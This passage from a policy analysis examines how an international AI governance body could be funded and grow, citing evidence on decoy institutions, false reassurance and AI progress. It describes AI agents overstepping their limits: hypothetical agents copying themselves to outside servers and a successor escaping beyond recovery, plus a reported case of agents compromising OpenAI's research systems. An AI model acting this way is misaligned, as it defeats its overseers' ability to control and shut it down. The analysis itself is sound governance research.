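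Members could also promise money without paying it in advance. The Bretton Woods Committee's *Understanding IMF Quota Reform* explains that under the IMF's New Arrangements to Borrow, a group of members provides a credit line that the IMF can draw on when it needs more money. The IMF used this credit line while the US Congress had yet to approve the 2010 quota increase. For an AI body, the promised money would have to be a grant, because the body would have no income from loan repayments to pay it back.

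**Fees on developers or computing.** The World Intellectual Property Organization gets most of its income from fees for international patents and trademarks. An AI body could similarly charge for tests if every member accepted the results. A compulsory levy is also possible. For example, companies that receive large amounts of oil by sea pay into an international fund for oil spills in proportion to the amount they receive.

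AI companies could easily afford such a levy. The $134.4 million in the example is less than 0.03 per cent of the largest cloud companies' estimated capital spending for 2026. But most of the money would come from a few American companies, so the US government could cut off much of the body's income by forbidding them to pay. Income from a levy on training would also fall whenever the body ordered a pause, giving its staff a financial reason not to order one. Founders could avoid this by charging for the computing capacity a company owns, whether or not it is in use.

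GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation and Safety* (1993) recommended an early version of automatic budget steps. The IAEA would treat the cost of new inspection duties as unavoidable, so its budget could rise with them despite the budget freeze. The State Department supported the proposal, but the IAEA's board did not accept it.

Founders would have a better chance of agreeing on such a rule before members get used to a freeze. They could set a price for each type of task and forbid members to add a task without paying for it. A cost estimate alone would not be enough, because the UN already prepares one before the General Assembly votes on new work, and governments often respond by asking for the work "within existing resources", as they did with the AI panel and the Global Dialogue. Large contributors would probably also want a limit on each year's increase. At 15 per cent a year, the budget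 would take five years to double, so the body would need a reserve or a larger first increase after a crisis.

Members could normally set the budget by consensus but let a two-thirds majority increase it for a year after declaring an emergency. The declaration must not require consensus, or one government could block the increase by blocking the declaration. Similarly, since 1950 the UN General Assembly has been able to recommend action by a two-thirds vote when a veto stops the Security Council from acting. In 1956 the Assembly used this procedure to send peacekeepers to Egypt after Britain and France had vetoed action over Suez.

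The Soviet Union refused to pay its share of that operation's costs, even after the International Court of Justice advised in 1962 that they were UN expenses, which members have to pay. A looser voting rule therefore works best with money that members have already paid or promised.

### Why large contributors want limits

Governments defend these limits as a condition of joining. A finance ministry can accept an organization more easily if it knows what the organization will cost, and a country that pays a fifth of the budget does not want a majority of small contributors to decide its size. The United States has stayed in the IMF, where it can veto major changes. It left WHO, where it had one vote like every other member, and President Trump complained in his withdrawal order that US payments were unfairly high. He also gave other reasons, including WHO's response to COVID-19, so the comparison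 is only suggestive. But a body with generous funding rules might well lose, or never gain, the members whose money and data centres it most needs.

Contributions to an AI body would be small. With a 22 per cent share, the United States would pay $11 million a year towards the original $50 million budget and about $30 million towards the fully funded one. The objection is more likely to be about control or the precedent for other organizations, as it was with the IAEA.

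Founders could meet much of that objection by holding the budget for the original tasks to zero real growth and capping what each member could owe in an emergency. If the emergency budget could not exceed twice the ordinary one, the United States would know before joining that it would never owe more than $22 million a year at founding prices. Members could then double the body's work without first renegotiating who pays. They would still need a new agreement for anything larger, such as a permanent inspectorate.

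## Whether a modest body delays stronger action

Even a well-funded modest body could make a permanent inspectorate harder to achieve if people came to think it was enough. The public might relax because somebody seemed to be dealing with AI. Governments might point to the body whenever campaigners asked for more, and companies might cite their cooperation with it to argue against stricter laws. Experts who would otherwise press for strong rules might spend their time running the body instead.

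Any of these would count as delay only if it made strong rules arrive later, or made them less likely, than if governments had founded nothing. A weak body that has existed for 20 years without leading to strong rules does not prove delay, because governments might not have agreed on anything stronger without it, as with some of the weak agreements in Downs's comparison.

### Empty and inactive institutions

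In *Hostage to Norms* (2005), Radoslav Dimitrov, a political scientist at Western University in Canada, argues that governments sometimes design "decoy" institutions to prevent real rules. He developed the idea from forest politics, and his main example is the UN Forum on Forests.

At the Rio Earth Summit in 1992, governments failed to agree on a forest convention and adopted a non-binding statement of principles instead. They continued talks in two temporary UN groups and founded the UN Forum on Forests in 2000. It can discuss and recommend but cannot bind anyone. Under its founding resolution, members were to consider within five years whether to work towards a legal framework. They could not agree in 2005, and in 2007 they adopted another non-binding text.

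Dimitrov argues that governments feel obliged to stay in environmental talks that have failed, so they set up an empty institution instead of walking away. In an interview with the Ecopolitics Podcast, he says that governments then answer demands for action by saying they have already established something, and that the institution helps "neutralize any political pressures" for a meaningful policy.

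This explains why the Forum exists better than it shows that the Forum delayed a convention. Governments had refused a forest convention eight years before they founded the Forum, and they might have kept refusing without the Forum. To show delay, one would need to find governments that were ready to accept a convention but lost interest because of the Forum.

Other bodies become inactive without anyone planning it. In *Life, Death, or Zombie?* (2018), Julia Gray, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, studied 70 international economic organizations between 1948 and 2013. She counted an organization as alive in a given year if it held at least one meeting and its members traded at least as much as a standard model predicts from factors such as the size of their economies and the distance between them. If it still operated but trade fell short, she called it a zombie. Across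 all the years, about 52 per cent were alive, nearly 38 per cent were zombies and about 10 per cent were dead.

Trade can fall short for reasons outside an organization's control, so some of the zombies may have been useful. The Economic Community of West African States achieved little on trade but became an effective peacekeeper. Zombies can also recover. The Arab Maghreb Union met in full in 2012 for the first time in 18 years, and Gray counted it as alive again the next year.

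*Death of international organizations* finds that more than a third of the intergovernmental organizations founded since 1815 have ceased to exist. But zombie organizations are more likely than dead ones to give false reassurance, because governments can still point to their offices and annual meetings.

Gray doubts that states often design organizations to fail, because they would be unlikely to rent a building and hire staff for one they expected to be useless. She and Dimitrov may both be right, because her sample contains only organizations with their own secretariats, while the Forum on Forests uses the UN's existing secretariat. States have most reason to create a decoy when it costs little. The UN's AI panel and Dialogue therefore deserve some suspicion, because governments founded them without new money. An AI body with a $50 million budget would deserve less.

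In one version of Gray's analysis, the organizations in her sample with more ambitious plans for integration were more likely to be dead. The organizations that stayed alive tended to have staff who could act independently and offices in cities where people wanted to live.

### The carbon tax experiments

In 2019 three researchers from Carnegie Mellon and Fordham universities published six experiments, with about 4,400 people, that tested more directly whether a mild measure makes people less interested in a strong one. In most of the experiments, participants imagined they were policymakers and considered a carbon tax of $40 a ton. They also read about a milder measure, under which electricity companies would enrol customers in a green energy plan unless they opted out.

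In the earlier experiments, some participants could adopt only the tax, while others could adopt the tax, the green plan, both or neither. In the later experiments, the researchers varied which measure participants decided on first. The table shows the share who supported the tax.

| Experiment | People compared | Tax alone or first | Green plan available or first | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
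| 1A | 201 | 70% | 55% | Yes |
| 1B, tax described as in 1A | 401 | 72% | 63% | No |
| 1B, costs of the tax stressed | 399 | 46% | 38% | No |
| 2, costs of the tax stressed | 402 | 45% | 26% | Yes |
| 3A | 409 | 61% | 43% | Yes |
| 3B, graduates of a public policy school | 321 | 76% | 59% | Yes |
| 4 | 379 | 70% | 60% | No |

Support fell in all seven comparisons, although three of the falls could be due to chance. The combined effect was 0.30 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.22 to 0.37), which is fairly small but hard to dismiss. More than half of the policy graduates had held jobs in which they influenced policy, so experience did not seem to prevent the effect.

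When the researchers replaced the green plan with a mild measure to encourage retirement saving, support for the carbon tax stayed at 44 per cent, so people did not simply dislike adopting two policies at once. This suggests that an AI body devoted to training and access to technology, as WAICO mostly is, might weaken demand for safety rules less than a body with "safety" in its name would. But that depends on whether the public sees access and safety as separate problems.

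The researchers also found two ways to remove the effect. In the last experiment, they told some people that the green plan would have only a small impact on total emissions, and support for the tax returned to 72 per cent. When they told others that the government could use the revenue to cut other taxes, support was 73 per cent. Neither message significantly changed support for the green plan. Emily Ho, one of the researchers, said in a statement from Carnegie Mellon University that mild measures need not undermine strong ones if people have realistic expectations of them.

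Later studies disagree about how general the effect is. *Exposure to individual climate solutions does not reduce support for systemic solutions* (Ghasemi, Almasi and colleagues, 2025) reviews the evidence on both sides. In five experiments from 2023, David Hagmann and his colleagues showed people measures aimed either at individuals or at the whole system. Those who saw the individual measures held governments less responsible and thought systemic policies less effective. But in other studies, people who changed their own behaviour supported government action as much as before. In another study, people who recalled their past environmental actions became less supportive of a carbon tax, but they became more supportive if they considered how those actions fitted their values.

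Ghasemi and colleagues then ran their own tests with 303 people in Iran, 308 students in Australia and about 620 members of the Australian public. Participants rated lists made up mostly or entirely of either individual measures, such as lifestyle changes, or systemic ones, such as regulations. Support for systemic policies stayed high whichever list people saw. Zhao and Chen (2023), in *i-Frame interventions enhance s-frame interventions*, argue that measures aimed at individuals can even increase support for systemic reform.

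The results may differ partly because Ghasemi's participants rated lists of measures, while those in the 2019 experiments could choose to adopt the mild one. Founding an AI body is more like adopting a measure than rating one, so the 2019 results are probably the better guide. But all these experiments concern national or personal measures, not international organizations.

### When companies regulate themselves

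*Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018) studied voluntary environmental programmes run by companies, a case closer to AI governance. Telling voters, environmental activists and government officials about fairly modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek strict regulation. Writing for Stanford Graduate School of Business (2019), Malhotra explained that companies may go beyond what the law requires to signal that they are solving the problem and that stricter rules are unnecessary.

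The effect depended on how many companies took part. Malhotra and colleagues first reported, in a working paper, that it appeared only when nearly all the companies in an industry joined. In the published article a year later, they wrote more cautiously that it was strongest when every company joined. Among activists, broad participation mattered more than how much the companies promised to do.

The founders of an AI body should be concerned that cooperation by companies could weaken the demand for laws, because frontier AI has so few developers. A company standards body with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as members would already include most of the leading American ones. If they all also sent reports to an international office, the industry could appear united and cooperative even if the reports contained little. This could happen even if the companies were sincere.

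### From survey answers to governments

The results for officials and policy graduates suggest that informed people are also open to false reassurance. But the participants in the carbon tax experiments made a hypothetical choice a few minutes after reading about it. Governments decide over months, under pressure from ministries, companies and other countries. For example, a UN panel is unlikely to have influenced President Trump's opposition to limits on AI. Reassurance probably matters most when a government is undecided and public pressure could sway its decision.

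A rough calculation shows how much a modest body would have to help to offset the reassurance it caused. Governments must first be willing to adopt strong rules, and then succeed in agreeing on them and putting them into practice. Suppose the body lowers the chance that governments become willing from 70 to 55 per cent, the same fall as in support for the tax in the first experiment. If willing governments would succeed 30 per cent of the time without the body, the overall chance of strong rules is 21 per cent (0.70 × 0.30). With the body, they would have to succeed about 38 per cent of the time to match that (0.21 ÷ 0.55).

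Trained staff, tested methods and a record of past incidents could plausibly make that much difference to governments that are already willing to act, although nobody has measured this. These benefits would be worth less if the body kept operating but achieved little, while much of the reassurance it provides might remain.

### The ozone convention of 1985

The Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, signed in March 1985, is a useful test of whether a weak beginning causes delay. It committed members to research, monitoring and exchanging information, but did not limit any chemicals. The United States, Canada and several Nordic countries had wanted to restrict CFCs in aerosol sprays. The European Community preferred a cap on production capacity, and neither side would accept the other's plan.

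Governments kept working toward a stronger ozone agreement after signing the Vienna Convention in March 1985, so weak agreements do not always reduce the pressure for strong ones. In Vienna, they adopted a separate resolution asking the UN Environment Programme to continue work on a protocol, to be adopted in 1987 if possible. Two months after the signing, British scientists reported that the ozone layer over Antarctica was thinning severely every spring. Formal talks resumed in December 1986, and governments adopted the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, 30 months after the convention.

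The case is good evidence that a weak agreement need not delay a strong one. It is weaker evidence that an early body helps, because the convention entered into force only in September 1988, a year after governments adopted the protocol. The convention's members did not meet as a governing conference during the talks, and staff of the UN Environment Programme, which was founded in 1972, organized the negotiations. The Antarctic discovery and the new substitutes for CFCs may have mattered more than the convention did.

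Governments set a target date for the next step in both the ozone and the forest talks, so a date alone cannot explain why only the ozone talks succeeded. The United States, a major producer of CFCs, wanted limits on them. Some governments wanted a forest convention, but by the 2000s the United States and Brazil, which have a large share of the world's forests, were among its opponents.

Evidence from weak bodies has also helped lead to negotiations, as acid rain monitoring did in Europe. The UN's climate panel, founded in 1988 with no power over governments, published its first report in August 1990, and that December the General Assembly opened negotiations on the climate convention. The panel helped persuade governments to negotiate, but the convention they agreed on in 1992 set no binding limits on emissions.

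### The dispute over AI summits and UN bodies

Chesterman and Hall support the UN's AI panel and Dialogue but warn that they are only the beginning of a process. They also insist that voluntary commitments cannot replace public authority. They worry that public concern may fade, which is a reason to build an agency soon, but the carbon tax experiments suggest that an agency could itself reduce that concern.

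Leicht is more worried about wasted effort. As he tells it, Britain wanted its AI safety summits to become a permanent series, but other governments stopped following Britain in focusing on safety as they grew more interested in AI, and France eventually dropped the subject. He also doubts that cooperation between safety institutes will lead to serious agreements, because the American government nearly shut its own institute by accident. Many policy institutes still devote a major part of their work to designing international bodies instead of preparing for crises.

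The summits show that a forum can drift from its original purpose. But Leicht mainly criticizes people who design institutions that governments never establish, so the criticism is less relevant to the effect of a working body. A body's work may also remain useful later, since a strong inspectorate would need the testing methods that the network of institutes is developing now.

On paper, the UN's non-negotiating Dialogue resembles the Forum on Forests, but so far the UN's AI bodies have not clearly reassured anyone. Within five months of the Dialogue's first session, Singapore, the Nordic-led group and Guterres had all asked for more. Because the Hugging Face break-in happened in the same period, these calls do not show that the UN bodies increased pressure for stronger action, but they make it harder to argue that the bodies removed it. The review that begins in September 2027 will be a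 better test, because governments will then have to choose between adding to the two bodies and just renewing them.

### How founders could reduce false reassurance

The best-supported safeguard is a duty to publish what the body cannot do, because a similar message removed the effect in the carbon tax experiments without reducing support for the mild measure. Every annual report should open with a specific statement, such as "We received 140 incident reports this year. We tested no unreleased models, and two of the five largest developers sent us nothing. We cannot inspect a data centre or stop a training run." Governments might object to such blunt wording, so the founding treaty should let the staff publish it without members' approval.

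Founders could also copy Article 2(3) of the Vienna Convention, which preserves members' right to adopt stricter measures at home. A company could then not claim that a national licensing law conflicted with the treaty just because it was stricter. To address the problem Malhotra and colleagues identified, the body could forbid companies from advertising their participation as proof that their models are safe, and it could publish a list of the information each company had refused to provide.

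The order of negotiations may matter too. In the carbon tax experiments, people who considered the tax first supported it more and supported the green plan just as much. Founders could therefore ask governments to debate inspections before incident reports, even if they expect a refusal. This may not work with diplomats, who could use the argument over inspections as a reason to end the talks.

Gray's results also favour giving the staff real independence and putting the headquarters in a city where AI specialists would want to live. Her evidence on location is indirect, because she measured each city's attractiveness by the hardship pay the US State Department gives its employees there. Choosing an attractive city is still a sensible precaution for a body that would compete with AI companies for staff.

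### How observers could detect it

An annual survey could measure the effect on the public. Researchers could tell a randomly chosen group of respondents about the international body, tell a second group nothing about it, and ask both whether they support licensing for frontier AI. If support was 50 per cent in the first group and 60 per cent in the second, hearing about the body would be reducing demand for stronger rules. About 400 people in each group would usually be enough to detect a difference of that size. A third group could be told about the body and also read the statement of what it cannot do, to test whether the statement reduces the effect.

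Observers could record each time a minister or company lobbyist mentions the body while opposing a stricter rule. A few cases would prove little, because the speaker might have opposed the rule anyway. It would be more worrying if governments that supported inspections before the body existed began to argue that the body made inspections unnecessary.

Observers can also check whether the body is becoming a zombie. In an August 2026 United Nations University policy brief, Gray recommends comparing an organization's meetings and activities with its own past record to tell a temporary lull from lasting decline. Her earlier study adds unpaid dues and less senior delegates as warning signs. A new name is a less reliable sign. Declining organizations often rename themselves, but the network of testing institutes also changed its name and is still running joint tests.

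An active body can also give false reassurance, so outside researchers should count the serious AI incidents that are not promptly reported to it. The body's own staff would have a reason to prefer a flattering result. Suppose journalists, courts and national regulators uncover 50 serious incidents in a year, and the body had received prompt reports of 40. If it received prompt reports of only 15 out of 50 two years later, members would know that the reporting system was failing, even if the body had held more meetings and published longer reports.

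## Whether an AI catastrophe would leave time for growth

Warnings help an AI body grow only if governments have time to act before the catastrophe itself. The catastrophe may come too soon after the first warning, disable the people who would have to respond, or do harm that no later rule can undo.

### Three crises that defeat growth and one that allows it

A catastrophe could come before the body has time to grow. Suppose AI agents do most of a company's research. In March, one of them copies itself to servers outside the company, and engineers delete the copies. The AI body calls a special conference, but the agents keep working, and in July they help train a far more capable successor. By August, governments have a text on inspections ready to sign, about as fast as they moved after Chernobyl. The successor escapes before anyone signs, and nobody can find all its copies or shut them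 down.

A catastrophe could leave governments with no capacity to expand the body. Suppose a terrorist group uses a freely available model to design a virus. Within weeks, the officials who would negotiate AI rules are ill or looking for vaccines, the body's staff cannot travel, and nobody can prove that a model helped the attackers. Meanwhile, AI companies keep training models because data centres need few workers. COVID-19 delayed treaty talks in this way, though it was much milder than such a virus might be.

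The body could grow after a crisis and still be unable to reverse it. Suppose a company publishes the weights of a model that seems harmless, and a year later researchers find that a little extra training makes it very good at sabotaging power stations. Governments are intact and have plenty of time to respond. Within three years they give the body inspectors and ban similar releases, which may prevent the next mistake. But thousands of people already have copies of the first model, and the inspectors cannot collect them.

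In a hypothetical case of a contained failure, 40 banks in 12 countries use the same AI agent to process payments, and a faulty update makes it reject valid ones for a weekend. The banks go back to their old software, and the supplier's logs are enough to identify the cause. The AI body's member countries, whose voters could not buy groceries, agree within months to require tests of shared updates. Two years later, after a smaller failure, they also let the body's staff check those tests. The body can grow because the damage ends, the evidence survives and every member has a reason to want the rule.

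American regulators have responded to a financial failure in much this way. On 6 May 2010, share prices in the United States collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour. Five weeks later, the Securities and Exchange Commission approved a rule that paused trading in a share whose price moved too sharply, and it later replaced the rule with a better system. But the commission already had the authority to make these changes and did not need any other government's consent.

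### Bostrom's argument against trial and error

People have learned to manage cars, medicines and power stations largely by watching what goes wrong and making changes. In a 2002 paper, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that this approach cannot work for existential risks, which could wipe out humanity or permanently and drastically limit its future. In his view, nobody could learn from the first failure, so governments would have to foresee the danger and pay for prevention before they had any experience of it. He also warned that institutions and habits formed by ordinary risks may be poorly suited to this task.

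One of his examples is the first atomic test, in 1945. Some physicists had worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They could not safely test this, so they relied on calculations, which showed that the reaction would lose energy too quickly to spread. AI developers have no theory that would let them do a similar calculation for a new model.

Bostrom's argument rules out learning from the final catastrophe, but not from smaller accidents with the same causes. Supporters of a modest body are counting on those smaller accidents. In aviation, for example, *If Anyone Builds It* credits detailed crash investigations with keeping fatal accidents below one in every 20 million flight hours. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that AI developers can investigate their own accidents nearly as well, but they concede that people might learn something from a near escape if an international coalition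 were already monitoring development closely. A body that only receives reports would not be monitoring nearly that closely.

The case for growth depends partly on how much small AI accidents resemble large ones. If a model breaks into a computer system while trying to pass a test, the incident may expose weak security that would also matter in a larger escape. But it may show little about how a model would behave if it could hide its plans from its developers.

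### A simple model of the race

To see how the delays add up, suppose useful warnings arrive at an average rate of w a year, and an unrecoverable catastrophe at a rate of c a year. The body needs k steps of growth before it can prevent the catastrophe. Each step starts with a useful warning and then takes L years.

Two things have to go right in each step. A warning must come before the catastrophe, which has a chance of w/(w + c). Then the catastrophe must hold off for another L years, which has a chance of e^(−cL). The chance that growth finishes first is therefore:

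(w/(w + c))^k × e^(−ckL)

If w = 0.5 (a useful warning every two years on average), c = 0.1 (a catastrophe every ten years on average), k = 2 and each step takes two years, the chance of completing one step is 0.833 × 0.819, or about 68 per cent. The chance of completing both is about 47 per cent. If each step takes six months instead, the chance of completing both rises to about 63 per cent.

The alternative is to found no body and wait for a strong treaty. If such a treaty also arrives at a rate of 0.1 a year and works immediately, it is as likely as the catastrophe to come first, so the chance of success is 50 per cent. Growth does better than waiting only if each step takes less than about 20 months.

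These numbers are illustrative because nobody knows the true rates. Slightly different guesses would reverse the ranking, so the model is more useful for showing which assumptions matter than for the ranking itself.

The calculation is biased against founding the modest body because it assumes that doing so means giving up on a separate strong treaty. Governments could still adopt one, though the body might make them slower to act. The table therefore also gives the chance that either the body grows or governments adopt a treaty before the catastrophe.

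| Assumption | Steps take two years | Steps take six months |
|---|---|---|
| No modest body, strong treaty at 0.1 a year | 50% | 50% |
| Modest body, no separate treaty | 47% | 63% |
| The same, but the body lowers c from 0.1 to 0.07 | 58% | 72% |
| Modest body, treaty still possible at 0.1 a year | 61% | 71% |
| Modest body slows the treaty to 0.05 a year | 55% | 67% |
| Modest body slows the treaty to 0.02 a year | 50% | 65% |

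Even a small reduction in the danger could change the ranking. With two-year steps and no separate treaty, the body would match holding out if it lowered c from 0.1 to 0.09. Better tests and shared incident reports could plausibly achieve that, but only if they changed what companies do.

On these numbers, false reassurance would also have to be severe to make the body a mistake. With two-year steps, the body would have to delay a treaty's expected arrival from within ten years to within 50. But people who are more hopeful about a strong treaty have more to lose from delay. If the treaty would arrive at a rate of 0.2 a year without the body, holding out for it succeeds 67 per cent of the time. A body that halved this rate and grew in two-year steps would lower the chance of success to 61 per cent.

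Other assumptions bias the model in favour of growth. It assumes a useful warning every two years, but governments may misread many warnings. If a useful one came only every ten years, the chance for growth alone with two-year steps would fall from 47 to 17 per cent. Two-year steps are also optimistic, since the median time to a binding rule in past crises was about six years. With six-year steps and a useful warning every two years, the chance would be 21 per cent.

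Preparing a finished draft in advance shortens L and might let governments go straight to strong powers after a single warning. With one two-year step, the chance is 68 per cent. But warnings that persuade governments to take such a large step are probably rarer, and if one came only every five years, the chance would be 55 per cent.

The model also treats c as constant, though the danger probably depends on how capable AI systems are. If they improve quickly, c could rise while governments are still negotiating.

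### How fast AI is improving

METR measures AI progress with time horizons. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is how long a human expert would take on tasks that the model would complete half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon usually spends much less than two hours on such a task, because it works faster than a person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that the tasks are mostly in software, are tidier than real work and have clear rules for success.

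Horizons have grown faster than specialists expected. In January 2026, when the best measured result was about five hours, Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, guessed that the best model would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12, and Cotra (2026) called her forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. The estimate for Opus 4.6 was very uncertain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks that long.

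METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reported that some abilities continued to grow exponentially. It put the doubling time in METR's original plot at four months, the faster end of the UN panel's range.

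The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10 per cent in every variation. But errors in estimating how long people take could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Multiplying the horizon by the same factor also may not always represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026) estimates in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that going from three minutes to 30 was much easier for AI models than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

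Company data show more directly how AI helps build better AI. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, gives figures on the use of agents by the company's own researchers. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), in October agents completed 46 per cent of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13 to 35 per cent. Better models may explain only part of the increase, because researchers may also have become better at choosing what to delegate.

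*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that AI agents succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed 75 per cent of complex coding tasks for the systems that run finished models.

The strongest evidence that AI's help is speeding up AI progress comes from Anthropic, where METR's staff spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI. Its estimates of the pace ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier one, depending on the analysis, and the estimate fell to 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models.

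Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR's staff found most informative. An international body without a right to information would also depend on companies for evidence, and it might not even see what METR saw in private.

METR also ran a small experiment in which researchers had eight hours to make a training program run faster. Those using the newer model Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what users of Opus 4.6 achieved in eight (*Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, 2026). This 1.8-fold speed-up was measured on only one task.

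### Forecasts of rapid self-improvement

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, responded to the Anthropic findings by bringing its forecasts forward. All the forecasters in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. By their definition, this happens roughly when a company would rather lose all its human researchers than all its AI ones. They also see a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028.

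Most of the simple extrapolations by Lifland and colleagues give dates between July 2027 and mid-2028, while their main model, adjusted to fit METR's estimate, gives a median of February 2027. OpenAI's target for an automated AI researcher is March 2028. A superhuman researcher could shorten the time between a warning and something much worse, though it would not itself be a catastrophe. Of the eight texts that followed past crises, only the Chernobyl notification convention took effect so quickly that the same delay, starting today, would end before 2028.

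These forecasts deserve caution because they changed suddenly after one partly redacted assessment, and another assessment could reverse the change. Less than three months earlier, the chance of this much acceleration by November was under 4 per cent even in the group's most aggressive model.

### The case for slower progress

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the futurist and author Ramez Naam (2026) argues that the best-known charts greatly overstate what AI can do in real work. For tasks that models complete 80 per cent of the time, Naam compares extrapolated METR time horizons with estimates from OpenAI's and Google's internal data. The extrapolation for September was 26.7 hours, which is 133 times the estimate from OpenAI's data (about 12 minutes) and 177 times the estimate from Google's. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and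 October than the forecasts implied.

The gap is large enough to matter, though part of it may come from how success is measured. If a fifth of the tasks that researchers hand to agents are impossible or badly explained, a model would have to complete all the others to reach 80 per cent. Naam discusses this objection and the possibility that Anthropic is far ahead of the other two companies. But real tasks do include unclear instructions, so the low figure may still be a fair guide to how much work a company can delegate.

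Other tests support the view that models are weaker where judgement matters. METR asked models to design new tests for AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch AI, a research group, tried six models on its own everyday work and that none met the standard it expects of employees. OpenAI researchers also complained about agents' judgement, The Rundown AI reports, but said that an agent had helped generate key insights for training the company's latest model. If people still have to choose what to investigate, that could limit how much research speeds up as coding gets faster.

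The dispute matters a great deal for a body that needs time to grow. If progress is slow and c is only 0.02 a year, growth alone succeeds 85 per cent of the time with two-year steps and 91 per cent with six-month steps, while holding out succeeds 83 per cent of the time. Any of these plans might do. If c is 0.3 a year, growth alone succeeds 12 per cent of the time with two-year steps and 29 per cent with six-month steps, while holding out succeeds 25 per cent of the time, so slow growth is the worst plan and even the best one usually fails.

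METR's results are consistent with AI improving rapidly at work that a computer can check and more slowly at other work. This is only partly reassuring, because success at breaking into computers and copying files is easy to check. A model could become dangerous in those ways long before it could run a research laboratory.

Recognizing a warning also takes time. Anthropic has an early-warning threshold for AI that automates research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might plausibly have crossed the threshold already. The review came out on 5 November, nearly four months later. A body that could act only once everyone agreed that a warning had occurred would have lost those months.

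### What could act within days

Treaty procedures are unlikely to produce a new binding rule within a week, but companies, national governments and the officials who talk to their foreign counterparts can act that fast if they have prepared.

A developer can stop a training run without asking anyone. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research systems, OpenAI shut down the service it used for training, then restored it with tighter restrictions, according to its report *Research acceleration* (September 2026).

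The same report shows how a narrow pause can miss its purpose. On 7 August OpenAI put new security restrictions on its Astra models because of early evidence that they might have critical hacking abilities. In the training that OpenAI analysed, the computing power assigned to Astra fell by 59.2 per cent over the following week. But researchers moved other work onto the idle chips, and this offset about 85 per cent of the drop, so total use hardly changed. Reusing the chips is sensible if only one model is dangerous, but if the danger comes from AI research in general, a pause would have to cover the chips as well as the model.

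Companies also have a reason not to stop alone, since a rival may overtake them. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has called for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules.

A government can use emergency powers to order all the developers in its territory to stop, including those that would rather continue. The US Commerce Department's order to Anthropic in June showed that Washington can get a company to withdraw models quickly, although it relied on export controls, which lawmakers did not design for AI accidents. The proposed AI Kill Switch Act would provide a clearer power. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model on the European market, but that would do little about a model still in training in California.

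The United States has so much of the world's AI computing power that an American order could stop most frontier training for a few weeks without a treaty. The pause would be hard to sustain if China kept training. Emergency powers need time limits and court review, because a government could use a real or exaggerated AI incident to take control of a company or silence critics.

**Direct lines between governments.** During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, American officials needed nearly 12 hours to receive and decode one long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. The two governments agreed on a direct line the following June and had it working by the end of August, ten months after the crisis. They did this without creating a new organization or giving up any weapons.

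A hotline helps only if someone answers it. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon. The new incident channel between the United States and China would therefore need officials on duty at all hours, regular practice calls and a list of incidents that each side must report even when relations are bad. The first message could be very short, stating only that a model has escaped, that the government did not send it, and which computers it has reached.

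A modest body could pass the alert on to countries without such a line, along with instructions for finding and isolating copies of the model. It could prepare for this now without inspectors or the power to give orders.

Fast measures could also give governments time for the slow ones. In the model, if pauses and emergency orders halved the risk of catastrophe during the two years that each step takes, the chance that growth finishes first would rise from 47 to 57 per cent, the same gain as completing each step in one year. These measures would help most with the first kind of crisis, where the next model is the danger and a pause can delay it. They would help less if governments were too disabled to order them, and they would come too late for a model whose weights were already public.
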